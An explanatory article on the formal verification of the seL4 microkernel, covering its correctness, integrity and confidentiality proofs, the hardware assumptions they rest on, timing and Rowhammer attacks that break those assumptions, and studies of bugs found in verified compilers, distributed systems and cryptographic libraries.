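Refinement rules out an out-of-bounds write in the system call that changes a thread's priority. The kernel stores its queues in an array with one entry per priority, and it moves the thread from the old queue to the new one. If priorities run from 0 to 255 and a hostile program requests 300, a kernel without a check would write past the end of the array and corrupt whatever is stored there, perhaps a page table. The abstract specification doesn't allow a request to change a priority to alter a page table, so the proof can't be completed until a programmer adds the check.

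If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out buffer overflows of this kind, null pointer dereferences, crashes and endless loops throughout the C code.

### How the proof covers every program

The check on priorities has to work for any program that makes the call. Klein and colleagues achieved this by leaving the program's code out of the model. Instead, whenever a user program runs, the model allows the memory and registers that the program can access to change to any values. The proof must hold for all of these values when a system call, fault or interrupt returns control to the kernel.

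A call with three 32-bit arguments has 2⁹⁶ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than two trillion years. The proof covers every input at once because it treats the arguments as unknowns.

This adversary class is wider than those in most cryptographic proofs. The values that a program puts in memory and registers don't have to come from any computation, so the class includes programs that guess every password at the first attempt and programs that nobody could write. But an attacker can act only through the memory and registers that the kernel has given her program, so the model excludes, for example, programs that physically disturb the memory chips.

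### Integrity

A kernel that let every program read all memory would be functionally correct if its specification allowed this. But Klein and colleagues note that seL4's specification is a third as long as its code when both are written in the same notation, and much easier to analyse. They could therefore prove security properties of the specification and use refinement to extend them to the code.

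Sewell, Winwood and colleagues published the integrity proof in 2011. It refers to a policy, which the system's designer writes to state which programs may affect which others. In outline, the theorem has this form:

*If the capabilities in state s conform to the policy, and the kernel moves from s to s′ while program p is running, then p has permission to make every change between s and s′, and the capabilities in s′ still conform to the policy.*

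The last clause stops an attacker from acquiring a new capability and then using it. Suppose a car runs its music player and its brake controller on the same processor, and a malformed song file lets an attacker take over the player and run any code she likes there. If the policy keeps the two programs apart, she can't change the brake controller's memory or obtain a capability that would let her do so.

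The guarantee depends on the policy, so if the designer gave the player a channel for sending commands to the brakes, the attacker can use it too. The theorem also doesn't show that the brake controller works. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, the isolation proofs show that untrusted components can't interfere with critical ones, as on an autonomous helicopter that used seL4, but they don't show that particular applications are correct.

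### Confidentiality

Integrity restricts what a program can change, and confidentiality restricts what it can learn. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published the confidentiality proof in 2013. The theorem compares two runs that differ in a secret, because examining a single run can't show whether a program has learned the secret.

Let view(d, s) be everything that a group of programs d, called a domain, can observe in state s. Let s′ and t′ be the states one step after s and t. The theorem, called noninterference, is roughly:

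if view(d, s) = view(d, t), then view(d, s′) = view(d, t′).

The two states must also agree on the schedule. If the running domain may send information to d, the states must also agree on what the running domain can observe. Otherwise, every permitted message would count as a leak.

Suppose states s and t are identical except that a password manager holds the key 0110 in one and 1011 in the other, and the policy lets no information flow from the manager to a spy program. However long the system runs, the spy program's memory and registers are the same in both cases. An attacker who controls the spy program can't work out the key even with unlimited computing power, for much the same reason that she can't read a message encrypted with a one-time pad. This guarantee covers only what the model includes.

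The proof covers a slightly narrower class of attackers than functional correctness does. If programs could produce arbitrary values, the spy might guess the right key by luck in one run and write something else in the other, so the views would differ even though nothing had leaked. The model therefore lets each program follow any rule that determines its next action from what it can observe, which still includes every method of attack, known or unknown.

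Refinement preserves rules about what a single run may do, but it doesn't generally preserve secrecy. For example, the original abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready. An implementation that picked thread A when a secret bit was 0 and thread B when it was 1 would refine this specification, but it would reveal the bit to anyone who noticed which thread ran. The team had to remove such open choices from the specification before proving confidentiality.

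The theorem also requires a particular configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that confidentiality holds between domains, not between arbitrary threads. Each domain gets a fixed share of processor time, even if it doesn't use it all. If a domain could give back unused time, the next one would start early, which would reveal how busy the first had been. Only the timer may interrupt the processor, so device drivers have to check their devices regularly for new data.

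Until 2026, developers had to build one fixed schedule into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, has since added and verified a way to load schedules while the system runs. Developers can now give virtual machines long time slices during startup and switch to short ones afterwards.

A system must also start with capabilities that match its policy. For some configurations, a verified program can set up the capabilities from the designer's description of who may access what.

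### From C to machine code

The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler was correct. The team used GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may interpret an ambiguous passage of C differently from the proof. They later removed this assumption by checking the compiler's output instead of the compiler. One set of tools turns the machine code into logical formulas, and automatic solvers check that the machine code behaves like the C code.

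Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture to have it (Heiser, 2021, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*). According to seL4's own account of its assumptions, two of the solvers offer less assurance than Isabelle, so this last link is somewhat weaker than the others.

### What the proof cost and what it found

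Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which Klein and colleagues attributed 11 to seL4 itself and 9 to reusable tools and methods. It came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for each line of C. They estimated that a team could verify a similar kernel in six person-years. Using a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, they estimated that a conventional high-security certification would cost $87 million, and argued that it would provide far less assurance than the proof.

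The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* dates the end of the project to July 29, 2009, when the team removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof.

Student projects and work on a version for x86 processors had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof then revealed 144 more. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or failures to update part of the code. On Arm, for instance, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF to signal that no interrupt is waiting, but one part of the code compared the value with zero. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable.

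The C code contained no deep errors because the team had already found them during the earlier proof relating the two specifications. That proof led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which corrected mistakes in the algorithms or the design. Typical mistakes were missing checks on a program's input, such as the check on priorities.

Changing a verified kernel can take a lot of work. One new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. But a new kind of capability, which can be used only once, affected less than 5% of the code and still took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

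The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. AI may now be reducing the labour, since a team used AI agents to verify the xv6 kernel in 2026.

### Which processors the proofs cover

Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that people who download seL4 don't necessarily have a verified kernel. The proofs apply to particular processors, boards and settings. The following table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the results that Proofcraft has announced since:

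| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version (MCS) | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

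On an ordinary PC, the kernel has a proof that it follows its specification but no proof that the specification keeps programs apart. The row for 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode or real-time features lists two boards, of which one has all the proofs and the other has only the proof of functional correctness.

Security proofs don't carry over automatically from one processor to another. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains that on 64-bit Arm, the kernel loads the state of virtual processors and floating-point units into physical registers. That state may remain there when the kernel switches to another program, so the team needed new proof techniques to show that the other program can't read it.

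The real-time version of seL4 lets a designer limit how much processor time each program uses. Cars and aircraft need these limits when critical and less critical software share a chip. Proofcraft is now extending this version's correctness proof to 64-bit Arm.

All these proofs apply only to a single processor core. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly off, so the proof can treat nearly every system call as one uninterrupted operation. If two cores worked on the same kernel data, one could change it between any two steps of the other. A multicore version of seL4 exists, but nobody has finished verifying it.

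Lewis (2024) presented a plan that avoids most of the difficulty by running a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof for this design to be completed in the third quarter of 2028. Until then, designers who use several cores lose part of the guarantee, which is a serious limitation now that even cheap boards have four cores.

### What the proofs assume

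seL4's developers publish a list of what the proofs take as given:

| Assumption | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines that load the kernel and put it in its starting state |
| The hardware works | The processor must match its formal model, and nobody may tamper with it |
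| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The processor keeps copies of recent data and page-table entries, which the kernel must discard when they are out of date |
| The conditions on the kernel's own memory accesses are complete | People wrote these conditions by hand, and Isabelle can't tell whether one is missing |
| Other devices don't corrupt memory | Disk controllers and network cards can write to memory without going through the processor |
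| The model includes every way to leak information | This concerns confidentiality only, and it is false for timing |

The theorem that the kernel never crashes assumed that the kernel uses cache operations correctly, and this assumption failed in at least one case. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, including the verified ones. A program with enough capabilities could remove a page of memory from its page tables and then have the kernel clean the cache for that page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, and the whole system crashed.

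The assumption about devices narrows the class of attackers the theorem covers. A driver that controls a network card could make the card overwrite the kernel, so the theorem's "any program" doesn't include such a driver. The designer has to verify the driver or restrict the card with an IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can access as page tables do for programs. But none of the verified configurations cover the IOMMU, so using one adds hardware and software to the trusted base.

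The timing assumption affects only the confidentiality theorem. That theorem covers secrets a program might read from memory or registers, but the model doesn't include how long operations take, so the theorem doesn't cover what a spy program can observe with a clock.

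## Attacks through hardware: timing, memory faults and physical devices

The seL4 verification "has no concept of time", according to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019). This is because the verification models the processor using a formal version of its instruction set architecture (ISA), the manufacturer's definition of how each instruction changes registers and memory. The ISA leaves out how long an instruction takes and what else happens inside the chip, so that manufacturers can redesign their chips without breaking existing programs.

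Every theorem about software depends on some description of this kind. Engineers can prove that a circuit design implements the ISA, but that proof depends on a description of how circuits behave. Even a processor that matches the ISA exactly can do other things that an attacker can observe.

### Caches and speculation

Fetching data from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, so processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, where a read takes only a few. Programs on the same processor share these caches. A spy program can fill a cache with its own data, wait while a password manager runs, and then measure how long each part of the data takes to read back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the password manager used, and that can depend on the secret it was handling.

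Modern processors also use speculative execution. If a program's next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived from memory yet, the processor predicts the step and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results but doesn't undo the changes to the cache.

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives a short program that leaks in this way. The program takes a number from the user and checks that it is within the bounds of a table, A. If it is, the program reads that entry of A and uses its value to choose an entry to read from a second table, B. Suppose an attacker submits a number that is too large, and the memory past the end of A holds the secret value 83. If the processor predicts that the check will succeed, it reads the 83 and loads entry 83 of B, then discards both values when the prediction proves wrong. At the ISA level, the program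 never read the secret. But entry 83 of B is now in the cache, and the attacker can detect this by timing.

This is a version of Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018 together with Meltdown. Spectre works only if the victim's software contains suitable code, but Meltdown did not require this. On most Intel processors of the time, a program could speculatively read kernel memory that the page tables marked as off-limits to it, then recover the values from the cache.

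### What Meltdown and Spectre did to seL4's guarantees

Both attacks only read memory, and a program can't forge a capability by reading the kernel's, so seL4's functional correctness and integrity theorems stayed true and still guaranteed what people thought they did.

The confidentiality theorem is also still true, because its model has no cache. But users inferred from it that a spy program can't learn another program's key, which was false on the affected processors. Meltdown mainly affected PCs, for which seL4 had no confidentiality proof, but Spectre also worked on many processors in the Arm family, for which seL4 had one.

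Heiser has described the failure in two ways. *Insecure by design*, a 2018 post he wrote with Yuval Yarom on the microkerneldude blog, says that the attacks exploit no flaw in hardware or software, and cites Intel's statement that the devices were "operating as designed". On the seL4 mailing list in 2020, Heiser complained of manufacturers who "sell broken hardware" and wrote that verification has to assume sane hardware. The first description fits the theorem better, because registers and memory ended up as the ISA required, so the hardware worked in the sense the proofs assume. The proofs also assume that the model includes every way to leak information. That assumption failed, and seL4's developers had already listed it as false for timing.

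The April 2018 release of seL4 removed most of the kernel from the page tables that 64-bit x86 processors use while ordinary programs run, leaving little kernel memory for a Meltdown attack to expose. It also protected the kernel against Spectre. According to the release notes (seL4, 2018), this "does not prevent user processes from exploiting each other". The release includes optional settings that clear some of the processor's stored branch predictions whenever the kernel switches programs.

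### Time protection

Defences like these address published attacks. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) instead modified seL4 to stop programs from sharing any hardware state that could affect timing. The kernel either divides each piece of state between domains or resets it before another domain runs.

The kernel can divide the large caches by choosing which memory each domain gets. Part of a page's address determines where in the cache its data can go, so pages fall into groups, known as colours, that never compete for space. The number of colours is

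cache size / (number of places for each piece of data × page size).

The Arm board that Ge and colleagues used has a cache of 1,048,576 bytes, with 16 possible places for each piece of data and pages of 4,096 bytes, which gives 16 colours. If the password manager gets eight colours and the spy program gets the other eight, neither can push the other's data out of that cache.

The kernel can't divide the small caches and branch predictors inside a processor core this way, so it clears them when it switches domains. Clearing takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, and that delay would itself reveal information, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time before it continues. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel. Without separate copies, a program on the x86 test machine could signal to another by choosing which system calls to make, at 395 bits per second, which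 is fast enough to send a 256-bit key in under a second.

With separate copies, the leak fell to 0.0006 bits per attempt, which Ge and colleagues call closed or negligible. At one attempt every two milliseconds, the leak is 0.3 bits per second, so two cooperating programs could in principle still pass on the key in about 14 minutes.

They measured other leaks on the same machine, in thousandths of a bit per attempt:

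| Where the leak occurs | Unprotected | With time protection | Highest reading consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

Ge and colleagues attribute the remaining leak in the second-level cache to the prefetcher, which loads data that a program will probably need soon. The kernel could not reset the prefetcher. On the Arm board, time protection closed all the leaks they studied.

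With half the cache, most of the benchmark programs ran less than 2% slower on x86 and less than 1% slower on Arm. Switching domains on x86 took about 30 microseconds instead of less than one, which hardly matters if each domain runs for 10 milliseconds at a time.

Complete protection requires hardware support. According to Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, the x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested had no way to clear some of the state inside a core and no instruction to wait until a fixed time. Cheshire, a research platform that uses the open RISC-V instruction set, now provides both features in a single instruction, fence.t. It also has a large cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and clear separately. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, report that fence.t adds 0.4%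 to the silicon.

### How far the proof has come

A proof of time protection can't use an exact model of the processor, because manufacturers don't publish one. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by classifying hidden state only by whether the kernel can reset it or divide it. It makes the worst-case assumption that any address a program uses may change the resettable state in some unknown way. Its theorem, checked in Isabelle, shows that if a generic operating system resets, divides and waits correctly, a spy with a clock learns nothing beyond the messages the policy allows.

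To apply this to seL4, somebody has to prove that the kernel touches only addresses in the running domain's share of memory. While preparing this proof, Buckley and colleagues found a mistake in one of Ge's defences. Domains have to share a small amount of kernel data, and Ge's kernel read all of it at every switch to leave the cache in a known state, which works only if the designer knows how the cache chooses which data to evict.

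The proof is unfinished. Sison (2026) explained in a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, that the specification was originally meant to record every address the kernel touches. Many existing proofs depend on operations that change nothing, and recording an address is a change, so the plan broke them in more than 685 places. The team now wants to prove that the kernel's references never point outside the permitted memory, an approach that Nair (2025) began to work out in *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs*. They are working on that proof for the abstract specification and plan to move on to the C code afterward.

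Lack of money also delayed the work, which stopped when an Australian grant ran out and restarted in 2025 with German funding, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*. The planned theorem covers a single core and domains that don't communicate. If one domain is allowed to send data to another, the kernel can copy the data between separate memory regions, but Sison reports that copying adds 19–34% to the time per page.

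### The constant-time rule

Cryptographers try to write programs whose timing doesn't depend on secrets, rather than relying on the kernel for protection. A program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake takes longer when more of the leading characters are right, so a careful programmer compares every character before answering. The general rule, called constant-time programming, is that a secret must not determine which branch the program takes, which memory address it uses, or the inputs to any instruction whose duration depends on them.

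This rule is a leakage model, because it assumes that a processor reveals those things and nothing else. Programmers can prove that their code follows the rule, but they have to assume that the processor behaves as the model describes. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) point out that HACL*, a formally verified cryptographic library, assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, but on some Arm and older x86 processors it doesn't.

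In 2022 Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues disproved a less obvious premise with an attack called Hertzbleed. Constant-time code uses the same number of clock cycles for every secret, and programmers assumed that it therefore takes the same time. But a processor slows its clock when it draws too much power, and its power use depends on the data. A billion cycles take 333 milliseconds at 3.0 gigahertz and 345 at 2.9. By timing a server's responses, the team recovered keys from two constant-time implementations of SIKE in between one and four days. At the time, nobody had broken SIKE itself. Hertzbleed required only timing measurements, without the equipment that attackers connected to smart cards to measure their power consumption.

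GoFetch, published by Chen, Wang and colleagues in 2024, broke a third premise. The constant-time rule lets a program load a secret from memory as long as it doesn't use the secret as an address. Some Apple processors have a prefetcher that inspects the values a program loads. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher fetches whatever is stored there, so the chip uses the secret as an address even though the program doesn't. The team recovered keys from constant-time code for RSA and for the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *SecDMP* (2026) reports that newer Intel and Arm processors also have such prefetchers, and that the leak requires only that the victim's program keep sensitive data in memory.

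### Hardware–software contracts

Hardware researchers have responded by making a chip's leaks part of its specification. A hardware–software leakage contract specifies what an attacker may learn from each instruction. In one of Reineke's examples, a simple processor takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles for any other division. Under this processor's contract, divisions leak the divisor. A programmer can then safely divide a secret number as long as the divisor is public.

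To check a program against a contract, an engineer runs it on the ISA and writes down everything that the contract says each instruction leaks. Lau and colleagues then require the following of the chip:

*If this list is the same for every secret, then what the attacker sees in each clock cycle is also the same for every secret.*

This is similar to seL4's confidentiality theorem, but it also accounts for timing. Lau and colleagues proved it in Rocq for a small processor that predicts branches and handles interrupts, and it covers both known and unknown timing channels. They also combined it with a check on a Salsa20 cipher program to get a single theorem about that program running on the processor's circuit, so nobody has to trust the contract between the two.

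Their theorem doesn't rule out an attack like Hertzbleed, because it covers cycle counts but not power consumption. The processor in the proof has only a minimal instruction set and runs one thread. Reineke notes that commercial chip designs are mostly secret, so outsiders can't check them against a contract. Researchers can test open designs, as *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) does, but testing can't prove that a design has no violations. For the GoFetch problem, *SecDMP* describes a prefetcher with a proof that it leaks no secrets, and *SplittingSecrets* (2026) proposes a defence in the compiler.

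### Rowhammer

Timing attacks reveal secrets, but some hardware effects let an attacker change data. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge, in rows that it has to refresh many times a second. In 2014 Kim, Daly and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from the neighbouring rows and flip bits there before the next refresh. This effect, known as Rowhammer, occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year Seaborn and Dullien, two researchers at Google, used it to take over a Linux computer by flipping bits in its page tables.

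The seL4 proofs assume that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. Suppose a page table entry gives the music player access to page 0110, and an attacker who controls the player flips the last bit. The entry now gives the player access to page 0111, which may belong to the brake controller. A flipped bit isn't a step of the kernel or of a program, so neither the refinement proof nor the integrity theorem applies to what happens afterwards.

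seL4's developers acknowledge that their predictions don't apply if a cosmic ray changes memory. Rowhammer breaks the same premise but is much more dangerous. Eight gigabytes of memory contain about 69 billion bits, so a random flip is very unlikely to hit the one bit an attacker needs. An attacker with Rowhammer can first find out which bits flip easily and then try to get the kernel to store a page table there. An engineer who has measured how often memory fails by chance therefore can't use that figure to estimate the risk from an attacker.

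Memory manufacturers added circuits that refresh the rows next to heavily used ones. Frigo and colleagues bypassed these circuits in many DDR4 chips in 2020, and researchers at ETH Zurich and Google did the same for some DDR5 chips in 2025. On seL4, a designer who knows the memory's layout could leave unused rows between domains. But a program supplies the memory for its own page tables, so it might still be able to flip bits in them.

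### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution has failed in the same way, even though its devices are much simpler than a processor and its security proof needs no hardness assumption. The complexity of processors therefore doesn't seem to fully explain these failures.

In the best-known version, Alice sends Bob single photons, each carrying a random bit encoded in one of two ways. Bob chooses at random between two matching ways of measuring. Afterwards they announce their choices over a channel that nobody can tamper with, and keep the bits for which the choices matched. If an eavesdropper, Eve, measures each photon and sends on a replacement, she chooses the wrong measurement half the time. Bob's bit is then random, so about a quarter of the bits that he and Alice keep disagree. They compare a sample and discard the key if they find too many errors. The proof holds even if Eve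 has unlimited computing power.

It also assumes that Bob's detectors respond to single photons. In 2010 Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues showed that bright light stops the detectors in two commercial systems from responding to single photons, so that they click only when a pulse is strong enough. Eve can then measure each of Alice's photons and send Bob a bright pulse carrying her result. If Bob measures the same way as Eve, all the light reaches one detector and it clicks. Otherwise the light splits between two detectors, neither clicks, and Bob assumes the photon was lost. Every bit he records matches Eve's, so she learns the whole key without causing any errors. Gerhardt, Liu and colleagues carried out the full attack on a research system in 2011.

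Manufacturers can add a sensor to detect bright light, but device-independent key distribution is a more general defense. It lets Alice and Bob test their devices without knowing how they work. In each round, Alice's device receives a random bit x and outputs a bit a, while Bob's receives a random bit y and outputs a bit b. The devices can't communicate. They win the round if a and b differ when x and y are both 1, or if a and b match in any of the other three cases.

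Devices that follow instructions fixed in advance can't win more than 75% of the time. Call Alice's planned answers a₀ and a₁, and Bob's b₀ and b₁. To win in all four cases, the devices would need

a₀ ⊕ b₀ = 0, a₀ ⊕ b₁ = 0, a₁ ⊕ b₀ = 0 and a₁ ⊕ b₁ = 1.

Each answer appears twice, so XORing the left-hand sides gives 0, but XORing the right-hand sides gives 1. At least one case must therefore fail. Devices that share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time. A win rate well above 75% shows that nobody fixed the answers beforehand and limits how much Eve can know about them, whoever built the devices.

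This security requires equipment in which very few particles go missing. Alice and Bob have to count a missing particle as an answer, because Eve could otherwise make the devices skip the rounds they would lose. In 2022 Nadlinger and colleagues at Oxford produced a key this way with two trapped ions about two metres apart. In eight hours they obtained roughly 96,000 bits, enough to encrypt a few pages of text with a one-time pad.

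The proof still relies on the physical assumptions that Eve cannot predict the random inputs and that the devices contain no hidden transmitter. In 2013 Barrett, Colbeck and Kent showed that malicious devices with memory can also reveal an old key through the messages Alice and Bob exchange publicly when they make a new one.

### Whether a physical model can be complete

The premises that failed in these cases were all assumptions that some device does only what its description lists. Such an assumption covers every physical effect, including those nobody has thought of, much as a security theorem covers every attacker. A mathematical proof can't establish it, because it is a claim about a physical object. Measurements can refute it but can't confirm it, as Herley argues of security claims in general.

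A more detailed model doesn't remove this difficulty. Somebody could add power consumption and temperature to the processor model of Lau and colleagues, but would still have to find out whether the manufactured chip matches it. seL4's developers expect that there will "always be some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world". Familiarity with a device doesn't help much either. Heiser and Yarom note that Meltdown and Spectre combined features they teach to undergraduates, and that the vulnerabilities had been in plain sight for more than a decade.

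Designers can still protect against effects they don't know about. The fence.t instruction resets all the state in the core that the ISA doesn't define, including state in features that nobody has attacked yet. Device-independent key distribution would detect a manipulated detector even if nobody knew how an attacker had manipulated it. Both methods replace many assumptions about a device's internal workings with a few about what can get in or out, which engineers can test more easily. However, fence.t does nothing about a clock that slows down when the chip draws too much power.

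## What testers have found in verified software

Several teams have searched verified programs for defects of any kind and recorded where each one lay. Their findings help test whether proofs fail in their premises rather than their logic, as KRACK, Spectre and Rowhammer suggest. Each of those attacks exploited something that a proof had assumed, but they are famous because they worked, and researchers who look for gaps in models will mostly find that kind of flaw.

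If a theorem's premises are true and every step of its proof is valid, its conclusion must be true. So when a verified program does something its theorem rules out, either a premise was false or the proof checker accepted an invalid step. Testing can show which of these happens in practice, and which premises fail.

### Random programs for C compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers, including CompCert. They wrote a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs. Each generated program prints a checksum of its variables when it finishes. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If two compilers agreed and a third didn't, the third was almost certainly wrong.

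This works only if each test program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer, after which a compiled program may do anything. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these while still producing varied code.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and compiled another, without warning, into code that produced wrong results.

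Testers found eight bugs in CompCert that affected the code it produced, and a handful of crashes. Six of the eight were in the front end, which prepares the source code for the verified part and had not been proved correct. One test function checked whether −1 is at most the result of a logical "and", which is always 0 or 1. The comparison should be true, but CompCert treated both values as unsigned. A 32-bit −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295, so the comparison came out false.

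The other two bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction reserves memory and stores the amount in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. CompCert generated this instruction with the value −44,432. The description omitted the limit, so the instruction counted as legal in the proof. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into machine code, rejected it.

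Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the verified part that rewrites programs to make them faster, but they found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. They used about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer make its development version produce wrong code. This is strong evidence for the proof, because they had tuned their program generator, Csmith, to find middle-end bugs. But Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory, so the tests couldn't reveal mistakes in how CompCert handled those.

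### Servers that have to agree

Distributed systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, which must agree on the order of changes even when messages get lost and machines crash. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while a tool duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors.

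"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs across three systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. In Verdi, one of the three systems, servers used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check whether a client's data contained any, so a client could hide a second command inside the name of the item it requested. Verdi also erased its old backup before writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

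One of the 11 affected code that a tool had generated from the proved program. When a server falls behind, a function lists the log entries it has missed, calling itself once for each entry. With more than 500,000 entries to list, the function ran out of stack memory and the server crashed. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it would need.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers carried out each client request only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they already knew about the omission, and that their definition of correctness didn't include this feature. The other bug was in a Chapar test program, which contained a check that could never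 fail.

The last three were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program checked for the verifier's message that it had found no errors, but ignored the next message, which showed that the prover had crashed. It then marked the program as verified, even if the program asserted something false. The downloadable copy of IronFleet combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover failed to start and the error could go unnoticed.

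Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. In four unverified systems, developers had confirmed 12 such bugs within a year. The team warns against comparing these totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, while the verified ones were research prototypes. The team also concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed defects elsewhere in the trusted base.

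Among the verified systems, IronFleet had the least unverified code and no shim bugs. The testers also wrote tests aimed only at the code and tools around the proofs, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A helicopter under attack

Neither study involved an attacker. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes HACMS, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired a "red team" of professional hackers to attack vehicles. The red team first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their source code and their documentation, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, the red team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

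Engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which handles the camera and communicates with the ground. They used seL4 to isolate the camera software, which ran on Linux, from the software that passes commands to the flight computer. The red team got six more weeks, again with full access to the source code, and this time with administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into it. They couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the team repeated the attack while the helicopter was in the air with a pilot on board, and the attack failed again.

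In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the programme's quadcopter, and Gernot Heiser (2021) reported that they failed too. DARPA (2025) wrote that nobody had yet hacked the system.

HACMS is a better test of seL4's isolation than most, because the attackers were professionals who started with access inside the system. But it covered only some kinds of attack. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct, and the attackers had no physical access. They were trying to take over or disrupt the vehicles, so the test provides little evidence about whether a spy program could have learned secrets through timing.

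The improvement over the original vehicles also had several causes. On the quadcopter, for instance, engineers rewrote about 80,000 lines of code with high-assurance methods and added a check, missing from the original, that rejects commands without proper authentication. The comparison therefore shows that the redesign as a whole worked, but not how much the seL4 proofs contributed.

DARPA overstates the guarantee in *HACMS* when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". The guarantee depended on the hardware and the configuration, and seL4's developers concede that the connection between their theorems and the security of the whole helicopter was informal.

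### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen writes verified cryptography in the programming language Rust. Its library libcrux includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Another of its libraries, hpke-rs, encrypts messages for other software, including code that the messaging app Signal uses.

In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that Cryspen's libcrux library produced different keys and signatures from the same starting data on different computers. Some Arm processors lack an instruction that speeds up hashing, and the unverified code used in its place was wrong. *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), by Symbolic Software, a security company run by Nadim Kobeissi, opens with this incident and reports further defects in Cryspen's libraries.

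*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. The most serious was probably in hpke-rs, which counted messages with a 32-bit number and derived each message's nonce from the count. After 2³² messages the count returned to zero and the nonces repeated, as in KRACK. A program sending a thousand messages a second would reach that point in 50 days. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10.

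Another defect was in unverified code that called a verified decryption routine. The routine correctly reported an error when it received a forged message, but the calling code was written as if errors never occurred, so a single forged message crashed the program. The programmer had written the correct error handling just below and disabled it.

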